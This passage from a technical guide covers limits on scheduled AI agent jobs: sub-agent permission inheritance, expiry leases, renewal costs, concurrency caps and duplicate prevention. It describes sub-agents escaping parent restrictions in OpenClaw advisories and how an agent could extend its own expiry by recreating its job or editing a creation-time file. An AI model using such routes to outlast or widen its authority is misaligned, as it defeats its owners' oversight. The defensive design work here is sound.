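J keeps the job from using everything its owner can do. The owner of the mailbox job may be able to delete the whole mailbox, but the approval covers only reading and replying to messages. O(t) stops the job from keeping access that its owner has lost. P(t) lets the company change a rule for all its jobs without finding and editing each one.

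When a run hands work to a sub-agent or creates a follow-on job, the new agent or job gets a subset of what the run itself may do:

Allowed(child, t) = D ∩ Allowed(run, t)

D is the set of actions the run hands over. An intersection contains only what is in all of its sets, so a sub-agent of a sub-agent can't regain a permission that was lost further up the chain.

A sub-agent keeps every approval gate from the run that started it and may have extra gates of its own. If a refund needs a person's approval in the mailbox run, it also needs a person's approval in every sub-agent of that run.

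The rule is only as precise as the sets it intersects. If all three list "the mail tool", their intersection is the whole mail tool, and the agent can write to anyone. The approval has to be limited to "reply to the customer who wrote", and the software has to be able to check that the agent stays within that limit.

### When the owner loses a permission

Suppose the mailbox job's owner moves from support to sales, and an administrator removes their access to the support mailbox. If the job's permissions were fixed when it was created, it will keep sending 120 replies a day under the authority of someone who is no longer allowed to send any. If the software instead checks the owner's permissions at each run, the next run will fail.

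Live checks alone have the opposite weakness, because they can give a job access that nobody approved. If the owner of a mailbox job is later promoted and gains access to the payment system, the job gains it too. The table compares both methods with a combination in which the frozen permissions set the upper limit and the live check can only reduce them.

| Change after approval | Frozen permissions | Live permissions | Both |
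|---|---|---|---|
| Owner loses access to the mailbox | Job keeps it | Job loses it | Job loses it |
| Owner gains access to payments | Job doesn't gain it | Job gains it | Job doesn't gain it |
| Company bans links in replies | Job can still send them | Job can't send them | Job can't send them |
| Company lifts a ban that applied at approval | Job stays restricted | Job can use the new freedom | Job stays restricted until a new approval |

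The combination fails more often than either method alone. If the owner resigns on a Friday, the mailbox may go unanswered all weekend. An unanswered mailbox is better than a job running on authority that no longer exists, but somebody has to learn of the failure and approve the job under a new owner. The software also has to treat a check it can't complete as a refusal, or an outage in the permission system would disable the live check.

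OpenClaw documents this combination for scheduled jobs that use apps connected through Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. OpenClaw records which apps the job's creator could use and with what permissions. At each run, it requires the same account and limits the stored permissions to what current policy allows. If an app has lost its authorisation, the account has changed, or an action would need a live approval, the run fails with a message explaining how to recover and never falls back to broader or different credentials.

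Other settings follow the rule less closely. When an authenticated operator creates an OpenClaw job without listing its tools, OpenClaw stores an unrestricted policy, so the frozen part doesn't limit which tools the job can use. In Claude Code's desktop jobs, the "always allow" choices belong to the job, but each run also uses the owner's current personal allow rules. If the owner adds a rule next month for their own convenience, it will also widen what the scheduled job can do.

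GitHub explains that the compiler for GitHub Agentic Workflows fixes a job's tools, permissions, triggers and network rules in the lock file, but each run loads the written instructions afresh. Someone who edits only the instructions can change the agent's task on the next run, but can't give it another tool without recompiling.

Changing the software version can also change what a job may do. OpenClaw checks a job's access to OpenAI's restricted cybersecurity models at each run, but an older version that doesn't support the job's stored access setting could ignore it and run the job with different access. OpenClaw therefore saves these jobs in a form that older versions don't recognise, so they quarantine the job instead of running it. This doesn't protect copies saved before OpenClaw introduced the safeguard, or exported definitions that somebody has rewritten by hand as ordinary jobs.

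When a user archives a session, OpenClaw also disables every job bound to it, which ends those jobs' authority.

The "run now" button is an unreliable way to test a scheduled job's approval gates. In OpenClaw, a manual run keeps the authority of whoever starts it, but a run started by the timer doesn't inherit the request state of the conversation that created the job. An administrator's manual test may therefore do something that the scheduled run can't.

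### When the run starts a sub-agent

A sub-agent is an agent that another agent starts to do part of its work, usually with a separate context. The mailbox run could give each message to its own sub-agent, so a false claim in one email can't affect the reply to another. Under the inheritance rule, each sub-agent could read one message and the refund policy and draft one reply. It could not issue refunds, because the run that started it can't.

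In Anthropic's Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents on top of Claude Code, an agent can normally start a sub-agent without approval, even in `dontAsk` mode. To prevent this, a developer has to block the tool by name. A sub-agent's permissions depend on the main session's mode. Anthropic explains that when the main session is in plan mode, where the agent may propose changes but not make them, its sub-agents stay in plan mode too. Otherwise an agent could avoid review of its plan by handing the work to a sub-agent.

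When a main session skips permission checks, its sub-agents skip them too. Anthropic warns that these sub-agents get the same full access to the system, even though they may have different instructions and be less constrained in their behaviour than the main agent.

The documentation describes one case in which a sub-agent can have permissions the main agent lacks. When the main session is in Manual or `dontAsk` mode, a sub-agent runs in the mode its own definition sets, except that Claude Code never accepts a definition that would skip permission checks. A sub-agent whose definition lets it edit files without asking could therefore make an edit that the main agent would be refused. A developer normally writes these definitions, so the agent isn't granting itself permission. But whoever approves a job in `dontAsk` mode has to read the sub-agent definitions as well as the main one.

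Auto mode is stricter. It ignores the mode in the sub-agent's definition, and the classifier checks the work at three points:

1. Before the sub-agent starts, the classifier reads the task that the main agent wants to hand over and can block it.
2. While the sub-agent works, each of its actions goes through the same rules as in the main session.
3. When it finishes, the classifier reviews its work and its final report before the main agent reads the report.

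If the third check finds a report suspicious, Claude Code still delivers it to the main agent, with a security warning at the top. What happens next depends on how the main agent responds. OpenClaw's warning about outside content failed in nearly all of Maloyan and Namiot's trials, which is a reason not to depend on Claude Code's warning.

### Sub-agents that escaped their creator's limits

OpenClaw security advisories from 2026 describe four faults in which a restriction or an approval applied too broadly or too narrowly.

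In one OpenClaw flaw, a sandboxed session (one confined to an isolated environment) could start a child session under another agent that had no sandbox. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-25127 · Npm · Openclaw* (2026) rates this medium severity, at 6.9 out of 10. OpenClaw now refuses to start a child session that would be less confined than its creator. GitLab's *GHSA-p7gr-f84w-hqg5* (2026) records the same flaw.

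Another advisory, OSV's *GHSA-4w7m-58cg-cmff*, describes a flaw in OpenClaw that let a low-privilege sub-agent stop a sibling or redirect it to act with the sibling's own broader set of tools. OpenClaw checked these requests against the agents the parent could control, rather than only the sub-agent's own descendants.

A third fault affected limits on delegation. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-44997* (2026), restricted sub-agents could start child sessions that didn't inherit the limits on how deeply sessions could be nested, how many children they could have, or which agents they could start. OSV lists the fault as low severity, at 2.3.

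The most severe of the four, at 7.0, involved a standing approval. When a user permanently allowed a command, OpenClaw could save the approval for a wrapper (a program that starts other programs) instead of for the program it had started. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-41380* (2026), this made it possible to run arbitrary commands. Updating the software doesn't necessarily remove approvals saved earlier, so an owner who used OpenClaw before version 2026.3.28 should review them.

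OpenClaw fixed all four faults between versions 2026.3.1 and 2026.4.22. They show that a correct restriction on a parent agent can still fail to apply to its sub-agents, so the software has to enforce the restriction on every route by which one agent can start or control another. Four faults in one open-source product don't show how common the problem is, and closed products may have had similar faults that outsiders couldn't find.

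### When the run tries to schedule another job

Suppose a customer writes that they will send a photograph of a damaged product by Thursday. The mailbox agent might reasonably try to create a job that checks for it on Friday. The company's approval doesn't include creating jobs, so the software should block the attempt. The agent can instead add a reminder to the list that staff read.

If the company wants automatic follow-ups, it can include them in the original approval. The job's definition might allow one later run that reads the same customer's messages and sends one reply. The follow-up should also stay within the company's limit on how many jobs a run may start, and it should expire no later than the job that created it.

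An easy mistake is to treat the follow-up as the owner's own job. If the scheduler bases the follow-up's permissions on the owner's, Friday's job will be able to issue refunds, even though the mailbox run that created it couldn't. The agent would have gained that permission just by waiting until Friday. The scheduler therefore has to record which run created a job and use that run's permissions as the upper limit.

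OpenClaw's tool restrictions on jobs created through a chat work this way, and the agent can't widen the stored list later. A scheduled run may also receive a narrow permission to see the scheduler's status, see its own job and that job's history, and delete that job but no other. This lets an agent end a job that has served its purpose.

In Claude Code's desktop app, a task can change its own schedule or instructions only if the owner starts a run by hand and approves the change each time. By default, auto mode blocks an agent from launching another autonomous agent that runs without human approval or a sandbox.

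GitHub Agentic Workflows lets a job start another workflow if the job's definition permits it, with a default limit of one. Each workflow has its own compiled permissions, so even with that limit, the second workflow may be able to do more than the first. Whoever approves such a job needs to read both lock files.

### Gates that exist only as instructions

Some approval gates are written instructions to the model. OpenClaw's *Standing orders* describes how to give an agent permanent authority over a programme of work. The owner writes down what the agent may do, when it should act, what needs a person's approval, and when to stop and ask for help. OpenClaw recommends putting this in a file called AGENTS.md, which it normally loads into every session. One example, similar to the mailbox job, is an inbox triage that runs at eight on weekdays, sorts new messages and passes anything unfamiliar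 to the owner. In another, the owner reviews every social media post for 30 days, and then the agent has standing approval to publish.

Standing orders help explain a job's limits to the model, but they can't block an action. The agent has to recognise that a message is unfamiliar or that the 30 days aren't over. The agents in *Agents of Chaos* could also edit their own operating instructions, and an agent with that ability could remove an approval gate from its standing orders.

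Approval gates written in AGENTS.md may not reach the model. OpenClaw usually loads AGENTS.md and other workspace files, but its "light context" option for jobs leaves them out. An owner who turns it on to save money could remove the gates from the run, unless the agent opens the file by itself.

OpenClaw also gives isolated scheduled runs an "unattended run contract", which tells the model that nobody is present to clarify or approve anything. The final reply must be the finished work, not a plan or a question, and the agent must state failures plainly. The contract makes a run less likely to end with a question that nobody reads, but it doesn't grant permissions or enforce refusals.

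The contract lets a trusted scheduled job override part of it, for example by asking for a plan, and lets the job's agent remove the job once nobody needs it. It allows neither for a run that an outside system starts through a web address.

A prompt scheduled with Claude Code's `/loop` command can run only skills that Claude is allowed to start by itself. Anthropic notes that other skills reach the model as plain text. If a company had reserved a refund skill for staff, naming it in a scheduled prompt wouldn't run it.

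The other limit applies to the built-in maintenance prompt, which Claude Code uses when the owner starts a loop without giving a task. Irreversible actions, such as deletions or pushing code to a shared repository, may go ahead only if they continue something already authorised in the transcript. Judging whether an action qualifies requires interpretation, and Anthropic's reviewer has misread this kind of consent before. The owner can replace the built-in prompt with their own file, which might not include the limit.

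A restriction that the owner states in conversation is even weaker. In auto mode, the classifier blocks actions the user has told Claude not to take, but it relies on rereading the transcript each time. If the software shortens a long conversation and drops that message, the restriction can disappear. A scheduled run that starts in a fresh session never has the message, so if an owner says "no refunds until I'm back" on Friday afternoon, the restriction doesn't apply to the weekend's runs.

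Anthropic recommends a deny rule for a firm limit, since deny rules apply in every permission mode. A deny rule against writing to a folder blocks Claude's file tools and common shell commands, but a script that opens the files itself can still write there. An operating-system restriction would block the script too. Similarly, a job without payment credentials can't issue a refund by any method.

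### Separating the agent from the write

GitHub Agentic Workflows takes this last approach by default. The agent has no permission to change the repository. It proposes changes, and a separate job with its own limited permissions makes them. GitHub calls this arrangement *Safe Outputs*. In its threat model, GitHub assumes that the agent will try to read and write things it shouldn't, so the design doesn't depend on the agent obeying its instructions.

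If the author has turned on threat detection, another job first scans the proposed changes for signs of prompt injection, leaked secrets and malicious code. The author can add an approval gate after the scan, so the reviewer sees only output that passed. GitHub's infrastructure holds the job until someone approves, and the agent can't influence the hold. A company can also have the gate consult an outside policy system. If that system refuses or doesn't respond, the job that writes the changes never runs.

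GitHub says this adds one extra job per run. There is also a preview setting that shows every proposed change without making any. It would suit the first days of a new job.

The protection covers only changes that go through safe outputs. An author can still give the agent direct write permission or add custom jobs, and the list of permitted outputs limits neither. The protection also doesn't guarantee that a permitted change is correct.

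Separating the agent from the step that makes changes also deals with unanswered approval prompts, because no run has to wait for a person. The company could set up its mailbox in a similar way. The agent would read messages and add proposed replies and refunds to a queue, but it would have no permission to send mail or make payments. A separate program would send routine replies, only to the customer who wrote, and leave refunds for staff.

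At eight in the morning, staff would find the night's two refunds in the queue, hours after the runs that proposed them had ended. Permissions and policy may have changed overnight, so after a staff member approves a refund, the program has to check both again before paying. It also has to check that nobody has already paid the customer.

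## Setting an expiry and a renewal rule

Approval gates limit what each run of the mailbox job may do, but not how long the job keeps running. If everyone forgets about it, it will keep reading mail and sending replies until somebody turns it off. An expiry, or time-to-live, prevents the job from starting new runs after a set limit unless someone renews it.

An expiry works best against harm that builds up slowly. The agent that tried to scan DN42 ran up a $6,531 bill in about a day, so a seven-day limit would have come too late. Researchers have done little work on the slow cases. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works on persistent agents, found that only 72 dealt with authority. It found many ways to grant and check permissions, but almost none to make them expire with age.

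### Leases

An expiry that someone can extend is known in computing as a lease. In *Leases*, Gray and Cheriton (1989) defined a lease as a contract that gives its holder specified rights over property for a limited time. They proposed it for workstations that keep local copies of files from a shared server. The server might give a workstation a ten-second lease on a file, during which nobody can change the file without the workstation's approval. If the workstation crashes and can't respond, the server waits until the lease runs out and then makes the change.

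An owner who has left the company is like the crashed workstation, because nobody can ask them whether the mailbox job is still needed. If the job has a lease, it stops when the lease expires, without an answer from them.

Earlier file systems mostly used one of two extremes, which Gray and Cheriton describe as leases of zero and infinite length. The prototype of the Andrew file system checked with the server every time a program opened a file, and the checks overloaded the servers as the system grew. Its later version let workstations use their copies until the server reported a change, so a workstation that lost contact could keep using old data. Approving every run of a job resembles the prototype, and approving it forever resembles the later version.

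Gray and Cheriton estimated that ten-second leases would cut total server traffic by 27% compared with constant checking in the file system they measured. Traffic would be only 4.5% higher than with leases that never end, so a short lease would give most of the benefit of an infinite one. Renewing those leases took a computer a few milliseconds, but renewing a job takes a person's time, so the best term for a job is much longer.

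*Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes two levels of lease for agents that run periodically. The owner signs a standing grant that states the agent's maximum scope, its schedule and a hard expiry date. Each run then receives short-lived authority under the policies in force that day. For the mailbox job, the standing grant might last two weeks and each run's authority a few minutes.

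### What the limit counts

A limit can count calendar time, the job's age, its runs, or the time since anyone used its results.

| Limit | Example for the mailbox job | Where it fits | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Ends on 31 December | Work with a known end, such as a holiday sale | The work takes longer than planned |
| Age | Ends 14 days after approval | Work with no known end | Someone recreates the job, which restarts the count |
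| Runs | Ends after 336 runs | Limiting the total cost | A change of schedule changes how long the job lasts |
| Inactivity | Ends after 14 days in which nobody opens its reports | Jobs that people gradually stop using | The scheduler counts the job's own runs as activity |

A run limit is a poor guide to how long a job will last. A limit of 168 runs lasts a week for an hourly job, 24 weeks for a daily one, and less than three hours for a loop that runs every minute. If each incoming message started a run, a day with 300 messages would use up the limit, so outsiders could end the job by sending it enough messages.

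The scheduler in Cortex Code, an agent from the data company Snowflake, lets an owner end a job after a chosen number of runs, but it counts only successful runs, according to Snowflake's *Scheduled tasks*. A job that succeeds 80% of the time needs about 125 runs to reach a limit of 100, and a job that always fails never reaches it. Adding an age limit would stop both.

An inactivity limit has to measure what people do with the job's output. If the job's own runs count as activity, an hourly job is never inactive. Incoming messages are also poor evidence, because customers will keep writing to the support address whether or not the company still wants an agent to answer. Better evidence would be that staff opened the agent's report, or approved or rejected a refund it proposed.

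Some jobs should end when they have achieved their purpose. *Lingering Authority* (2026) applies this to coding agents. In its main example, an agent adding a timeout setting gets access to a second file when it needs to change that file, and loses it once that part of the work is finished. A job that waits for a customer's photograph could end when the photograph arrives. It also needs an expiry date, because the customer may never send the photograph.

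### What outlives an expired job

When a job expires, its credentials, its approvals and the things it created may remain. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that an access token can stay valid after its task is complete or expire partway through. It recommends tracking the token's lifetime, the task's lifetime and the time of approval separately.

Anthropic's cloud jobs show why credentials need their own limit. Anthropic describes how to replace or delete the secret token that lets an outside program start such a job, but gives no expiry date for it. The token can start only that one job, which limits the damage if it leaks. A mail password shared by several jobs would be riskier, and a company using one couldn't revoke it without stopping all of them, so each job should have its own credential.

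Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined eight production coding agents in *When Consent Outlives Context* and found that approvals can persist across tasks and sessions, beyond the circumstances in which the user gave them. The "always allow" choices in Claude Code's desktop app have no documented end date. According to Anthropic, deleting a desktop job leaves its past sessions in the archive and its instruction in a folder on disk.

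GitHub Agentic Workflows can also put an expiry on what a job creates. According to GitHub's *Ephemerals*, the workflow's author can have issues close after seven days, for example, or pull requests after fourteen. A separate maintenance job closes them. It runs once a day if the shortest expiry is five days or more, so an issue may stay open almost a day longer than the author intended. A user can keep an issue open by unticking a box in it. If someone turns the maintenance job off, expired items stay open, although the compiler warns about this.

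When the mailbox job expires, the company should revoke the mail credential and cancel the standing approval for routine replies. Refunds already in the queue can stay there for staff to decide. Unsent drafts should expire after a few days, since the facts behind them may have changed.

### Documented defaults

Recurring jobs in an open Claude Code session expire seven days after creation, including loops in which the model picks the interval. Anthropic says the limit "bounds how long a forgotten loop can run." The limit was three days in early 2026, and Anthropic had raised it to seven by late May. An owner who wants more time has to cancel the job and create it again.

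Other products leave the decision to the owner. Snowflake lets the owner end a job on a set date or after a number of runs, but the default is "Never". In GitHub Agentic Workflows, the author can set a deadline with `stop-after`, as a date or a period such as 25 hours or seven days. GitHub suggests it for trials, experiments and schedules with a limited budget.

In May 2026, GitHub documented that any recompilation reset that deadline. By October, recompiling kept the original deadline unless the author added `--refresh-stop-time`, so renewal is now a deliberate step that a reviewer can look for.

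| Recurring job | Limit unless the owner sets one | What happens at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, open session | 7 days | One last run, then the job deletes itself |
| Claude Code, desktop | None documented | Not applicable |
| Claude Code, cloud | None documented | Not applicable |
| Qoder, command line | 7 days | The scheduler deletes the job |
| Snowflake Cortex Code | None | With an end date set, no new runs after it |
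| GitHub Agentic Workflows | None | With `stop-after` set, no new runs, and current runs finish |

In Claude Code, the jobs that last longest have the weakest expiry limits. Session jobs expire after seven days as a second safeguard, since they normally end with their session. Cloud jobs outlast the session and have no documented expiry. Anthropic recommends cloud and desktop jobs to users who need a job to last longer than a week.

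People choose a durable job because they want it to keep working, and a daily report that disappeared every week would annoy them. But a job that needs no attention is also the easiest to forget. A job can be durable and still expire. According to the *Scheduled Task Reference* for Qoder, a command-line coding agent, Qoder saves recurring jobs to disk so they survive a restart, but deletes them seven days after creation. Its jobs run only while the program is open, so they are less durable than cloud jobs.

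If the owner's GitHub connection is missing or has expired, Claude Code skips a cloud job's runs for up to 72 hours and then turns the job off. It also puts cloud jobs on hold while the owner's subscription is paused. Neither rule stops a forgotten job if the connection still works and the company still pays for the subscription.

If the scheduler has no expiry setting, the company can put an end date on the job's mail credential, provided the mail system allows it. The runs would continue and cost money, but they couldn't read or send mail. A small script that turns off jobs past their end date would save that money too. Writing the date into the agent's instruction is weaker, because the scheduler would still start every run.

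### The cost of a term

A longer term lets an abandoned job do more damage, but a shorter one gives staff more renewals to handle. The table is based on the worst case, in which the owner abandons the hourly mailbox job just after renewing it. The last column shows the work of renewing 60 jobs with the same term.

| Term | Runs after abandonment | Cost | Replies sent | Renewals per day for 60 jobs |
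|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 24 | $9.60 | 120 | 60 |
| 7 days | 168 | $67 | 840 | 8.6 |
| 30 days | 720 | $288 | 3,600 | 2 |
| 90 days | 2,160 | $864 | 10,800 | 0.7 |
| None, after one year | 8,760 | $3,504 | 43,800 | 0 |

Staff renew jobs only on working days, so a seven-day term means 12 renewals a working day, which take an hour at five minutes each. A thirty-day term cuts that to about 14 minutes. A ninety-day term saves only about nine minutes more and triples the possible cost of each abandoned job.

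A simple model shows how to balance the two. Let r be the cost of one renewal, c the daily cost of an abandoned job, including any harm it does, and L the number of days for which a job typically stays useful. With a term of T days, renewals cost r/T a day. If owners abandon jobs at random points in the term, an abandoned job runs for T/2 more days on average, and this happens once in every L days. The average daily cost of a job's expiry rule is therefore:

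cost(T) = r/T + cT/(2L)

The cost is lowest when the two parts are equal, which gives:

T = √(2rL/c)

Suppose a renewal takes five minutes of an employee's time, which costs $3.33 at $40 an hour, and jobs stay useful for a year on average. The best term for the mailbox job is then about 16 days, counting only its running cost of $9.60 a day. A job that runs once a day for $0.40 could go 78 days between renewals. If an abandoned job could do $100 of harm a day, the best term falls to about five days.

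Making renewal easier also shortens the best term. If renewing the mailbox job took one minute, the best term would be about seven days. The exact length of the term matters less than having a limit. At five minutes per renewal, the rule costs about $0.42 a day with the best term, $0.57 with a seven-day term and $0.51 with a thirty-day term.

Nobody has published figures for how often people abandon agent jobs, so a company would have to guess L at first and correct it from its own records. The model also uses averages, which don't rule out a single loss larger than the company could bear, so the term needs an upper limit equal to the largest acceptable loss divided by c. If the company would accept losing at most $150 to a forgotten mailbox job, the term can't exceed 15 days, and a two-week term satisfies both calculations.

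Shortening a job's term doesn't make it safe if a single run could do unacceptable harm. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes standing permissions only for routine, low-stakes tasks whose effects are easy to reverse. For other tasks, the company needs to require approval before the harmful action, however often it renews the job.

A new job should start with a shorter term than the calculation gives, perhaps a week, because the company knows least about it then. The first renewal is a good time to compare the job's actual cost with the estimate and read some of its replies.

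### Who renews, and what they check

Only someone who could have approved a job should renew it. They should check that the job is still appropriate, even if nobody has edited it. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) argues that current evidence should justify an agent's authority at all times, and that this authority can become inappropriate without any change to the agent. The mailbox job's outdated refund period is an example.

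Five minutes is enough to compare the job's instruction with the current policy, read a few recent replies, and check what the job spent. The person renewing the job should also ask whether anyone still uses its output and whether the owner still has the role that justified it. If nobody can name a current user, the job should lapse.

A job has no real expiry if the agent running it can renew it. In a Claude Code session, Claude has the tools to create and delete scheduled jobs. If its instruction is to keep watching until a problem is fixed, cancelling the job on the sixth day and creating an identical one, with another seven days to run, would look like a reasonable way to comply. Qoder stores each job's creation time in a file inside the project folder. If its scheduler calculates the job's age from that file, an agent that can edit the project could extend the job by changing the creation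 time.

The agent may end its job early, as OpenClaw allows, or ask for a renewal, but only a person should be able to approve the renewal. If a run creates a replacement for its own job, the scheduler should give the replacement the original expiry date, as it should for any follow-up job.

Automatic renewal also defeats the purpose of an expiry date. A scheduler could renew every job that ran without errors, but an abandoned job that works perfectly would pass that test every time. Gray and Cheriton noted a similar problem with workstations that renew leases before they need to, since an idle workstation keeps extending its leases on files nobody is using.

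People can also renew out of habit. If the renewer recognises an abandoned job with probability q at each renewal, a job with a term of T days runs for an average of T(1/q − 1/2) days after its owner stops needing it. That is half a term if the renewer always recognises abandoned jobs, and one and a half terms if they miss half of them at each renewal. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* warns that asking for approval too often leads to fatigue and broad "remember my approval" grants. A weekly renewal that people approve without reading could therefore protect the company less than a careful monthly one.

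Grouping renewals can reduce the work while still requiring a decision on each job. Gray and Cheriton suggested combining the leases on rarely changed system files and extending them all with one message. The server would end a file's lease by leaving that file out of the next message. The company could handle its harmless jobs similarly, with one monthly list on which each owner ticks the jobs to keep. Jobs that nobody ticks would lapse. Adding a "renew all" button would in effect make renewal automatic again.

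### Expiry in the middle of work

An expiry should normally prevent new runs and let current ones finish, since interrupting the agent can leave work half done. GitHub's deadline works this way, and GitHub also limits the agent's part of a run to 20 minutes by default, so an agent that starts just before the deadline can't work for long after it. Stopping a run that is already causing harm requires a separate control. A Claude Code job runs once more after reaching its limit, which is harmless if the job only checks a mailbox but might do harm if it makes a payment.

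If an agent's mail credential expires during a run, the agent may have sent some replies and be unable to send the rest. Before starting a run, the scheduler should check that each credential will stay valid for longer than the run is allowed to take.

Some work continues from one run to the next. If a customer has promised a photograph by Thursday and the mailbox job expires on Wednesday, nobody will look for the photograph. The owner should get a warning several days before the job expires, with a list of its unfinished work. Ordinary code can produce that list from the record of answered messages, so the list doesn't depend on the agent recognising its last run.

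### Jobs that protect something

Forgetting to renew a job is safe only if the company is safe when the job stops. Suppose another hourly job compares the refunds the company has paid with those that staff approved, and reports any difference. If that job expires, staff could see no reports and assume that the refunds match. GitHub's maintenance job has the same problem, because other items stay open past their expiry when it stops.

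A protective job can go out of date like any other, so it should still expire, but the company has to notice when it does. The expiry warning should go to a second person as well as the owner. The job should also send a short message after every successful check, and a separate program should raise an alarm if no message arrives for, say, three hours. That program needs no language model and can run on another system.

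The job can also lose its permissions in stages. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) proposes that an agent start with a small baseline of authority, borrow more when a task needs it, and return to the baseline when the lease on the extra authority expires. The proposal concerns permissions that change during an agent's work, but a scheduler could apply the same idea to an expired job. On the expiry date, the mailbox agent could lose its ability to send replies but keep sorting messages and drafting answers for one more week. The extra week would cost up to $67, and customers would wait longer for answers, but staff would see the unsent drafts pile up and have time to decide whether to renew the job.

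## Capping concurrent runs, retries and spending

Before its expiry date, a job can still start too many runs at once, repeat its own work or spend a month's budget in a day.

### Why runs pile up

Runs overlap when a job starts them faster than they finish. Over time, the average number of active runs equals the rate at which they start multiplied by how long each one lasts. Queueing theorists call this Little's law:

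L = λ × W

In the formula L = λW, L is the average number of active runs, λ is the number of starts per hour, and W is the average length of a run in hours. If a job starts every 5 minutes and each run takes 20 minutes, then λ is 12, W is one third, and an average of 4 runs are active at once. The hourly mailbox job, with runs of about two minutes, averages 0.03 active runs. If the mail service slowed down and each run took 90 minutes, the average would rise to 1.5 with no change to the schedule.

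The formula also gives the worst case if W is the longest time a run may take. With GitHub's default limit of 20 minutes for the agent, the five-minute job stays at about 4 active runs. With OpenClaw's 60-minute limit, it could reach 12. Hermes limits idle time instead. According to Nous Research's *Cron Internals*, a run ends by default after ten minutes without activity, but it can continue for hours if it keeps calling tools. This limit therefore wouldn't stop an agent stuck in a loop of tool calls.

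A concurrency cap limits how many runs are active at once, but the scheduler still has to handle the runs that exceed it. If a job is scheduled every five minutes and each run takes 20 minutes, a cap of one lets only 3 of the 12 runs scheduled each hour finish. If the scheduler skips the other 9, they never happen. If it queues them, the backlog grows by 9 every hour, so after a day 216 runs are waiting and a new one would wait 72 hours to start. A cap of four would just keep up, with no spare capacity to clear a backlog after a slow hour.

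### When a run is due and the previous one is still going

Schedulers for ordinary software have handled overlapping runs for years. Kubernetes is a widely used system for running programs on groups of computers. Its *CronJob* page describes three settings: allow overlapping runs (the default), forbid them, or replace the old run with the new one. Temporal, a system for running long software processes, can also queue the new run. The table shows how each choice affects the job scheduled every five minutes whose runs take 20 minutes.

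| Choice | Result | Harm if the agent sends messages | Harm if it edits files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skip | 3 runs an hour, 9 never start | An urgent message waits for a later run | Files stay out of date for longer |
| Queue | 3 runs an hour, the backlog grows by 9 | Messages go out about matters already settled | Old changes land on newer files |
| Replace | 12 runs start each hour and none finishes | Replies go out that the agent had no time to record | Files stay half edited |
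| Allow | About 4 runs at once | Two runs answer the same customer | One run overwrites another's change |

Skipping suits the mailbox job, because the next run reads every message the skipped one would have read. But the job can miss more runs than the formula suggests. Temporal's *Troubleshoot missed Schedule Actions* gives the example of a job scheduled every five minutes whose first run takes 22 minutes. The next run starts at minute 25, so if every run took that long, there would be 2.4 an hour.

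A queue needs a limit and a rule for which runs to drop when it is full. Temporal's one-place queue keeps the oldest waiting run, whereas GitHub's normally keeps the newest. In May, GitHub (2026) added an option to queue up to 100 runs, which the five-minute job would fill in about 11 hours. Temporal's longer queue holds roughly 1,000 runs, which the same job would fill in four to five days. Temporal can also discard runs that have waited too long, which is useful when a late run would be wrong, such as a reminder to customers that a sale ends tonight.

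Replacing runs is the most dangerous choice for an agent that acts on the outside world. In the example, the scheduler would stop every run after five minutes, perhaps just after it had sent a reply. Temporal can instead send the old run a cancellation request and wait for it to close before starting the new one. This gives the old run a chance to save its records, but the new run is delayed if the old one is slow to respond.

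In Claude Code, a scheduled prompt waits until the current turn ends, so runs within a session don't overlap. The job scheduled every five minutes would therefore run about three times an hour and keep the session busy almost constantly.

The cap also has to cover the right group of runs. Kubernetes applies its setting to each scheduled job separately, so two different jobs can still run at the same time, even if both answer the same mailbox. In GitHub, an author can put several workflows into one named group, and GitHub's *Control the concurrency of workflows and jobs* explains that only one member of a group runs at a time. For the invented company, the group should include every job that uses the support mailbox, including any that sends from it.

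### Preventing duplicate actions

Capping an agent at one concurrent run doesn't prevent every duplicate. A retry can repeat replies that a failed run already sent, and a scheduler can start the same run twice. According to its documentation, the Kubernetes controller occasionally creates two runs for one scheduled time, or none. The documentation recommends making jobs idempotent, so that doing the work twice has the same effect as doing it once. An agent that writes and sends a new reply each time it runs is not idempotent.

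A unique action key solves much of this problem. It is a name for the action that stays the same whichever run attempts it. For a reply, it could combine the word "reply" with the identifier of the customer's message. The program that sends the mail then works as follows:

1. It tries to add the key to a database table that accepts each key only once.
2. If the key is already there, it doesn't send anything and reports to the agent that an earlier attempt exists.
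3. If the key is new, it sends the reply and then marks the key as sent.

The database has to check for the key and add it in a single operation. Otherwise, two runs could both find no key and both send.

The contents of the key determine which duplicates it prevents. Hermes delivers the result of a scheduled run through a queue keyed by that run's identifier, which stops one result from going out twice but wouldn't stop two runs from answering the same customer. The text of a reply doesn't belong in the key, since the model will word it differently next time. For a refund, the order number and the item would work better than the customer's name alone, which would block a second, legitimate refund. Including the amount would let a duplicate through if the agent calculated a slightly different figure.

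If the program crashes after adding the key but before marking the delivery as sent, it's unclear whether the delivery went out. Hermes, like OpenClaw, doesn't retry in that case, so somebody has to check. The program can safely retry if the mail or payment service accepts action keys, because the service can then recognise the repeat.

Keys help less with files, because two runs may make different changes that should both be kept. Suppose two runs read the same price list, then each corrects a different line and saves the whole file. The later save removes the earlier correction. Software can prevent this by refusing to save a file that has changed since the run read it, or by giving each run its own copy and combining the changes afterwards.

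### Missed runs

A scheduler that has been offline can skip the runs it missed, run once to catch up, or make up every missed run. In Claude Code, if a session job comes due several times while the agent is busy, the job runs once when the session is idle again. Anthropic says Claude Code does not make up runs missed while the session was closed, and a restored job waits for its next scheduled time.

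Hermes still runs a job that is late by less than half its interval. This allowance is at least two minutes and at most two hours, so the hourly mailbox job gets thirty minutes. After a longer delay, Hermes replaces all the missed runs with one catch-up run. If the operator has turned catch-up off, Hermes skips them and logs the reason. OpenClaw also catches up on recurring jobs by default, but it has a setting to skip missed runs, which avoids out-of-date reminders and unneeded model calls.

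One catch-up run is right for the mailbox job. After a 62-hour outage, 62 separate runs would cost $24.80, and most would have nothing left to do. But for a job that reports each hour's sales, one ordinary run would cover only the last hour, so its instruction could tell the agent to cover everything since the last completed report.

Pausing a job can create a backlog too. Kubernetes counts the runs that come due during a pause as missed, and if the job has no starting deadline, it schedules them as soon as someone resumes the job. Hermes makes at most one catch-up run after a pause. An owner who paused a job because it was sending wrong replies should therefore check which runs will start when it resumes.

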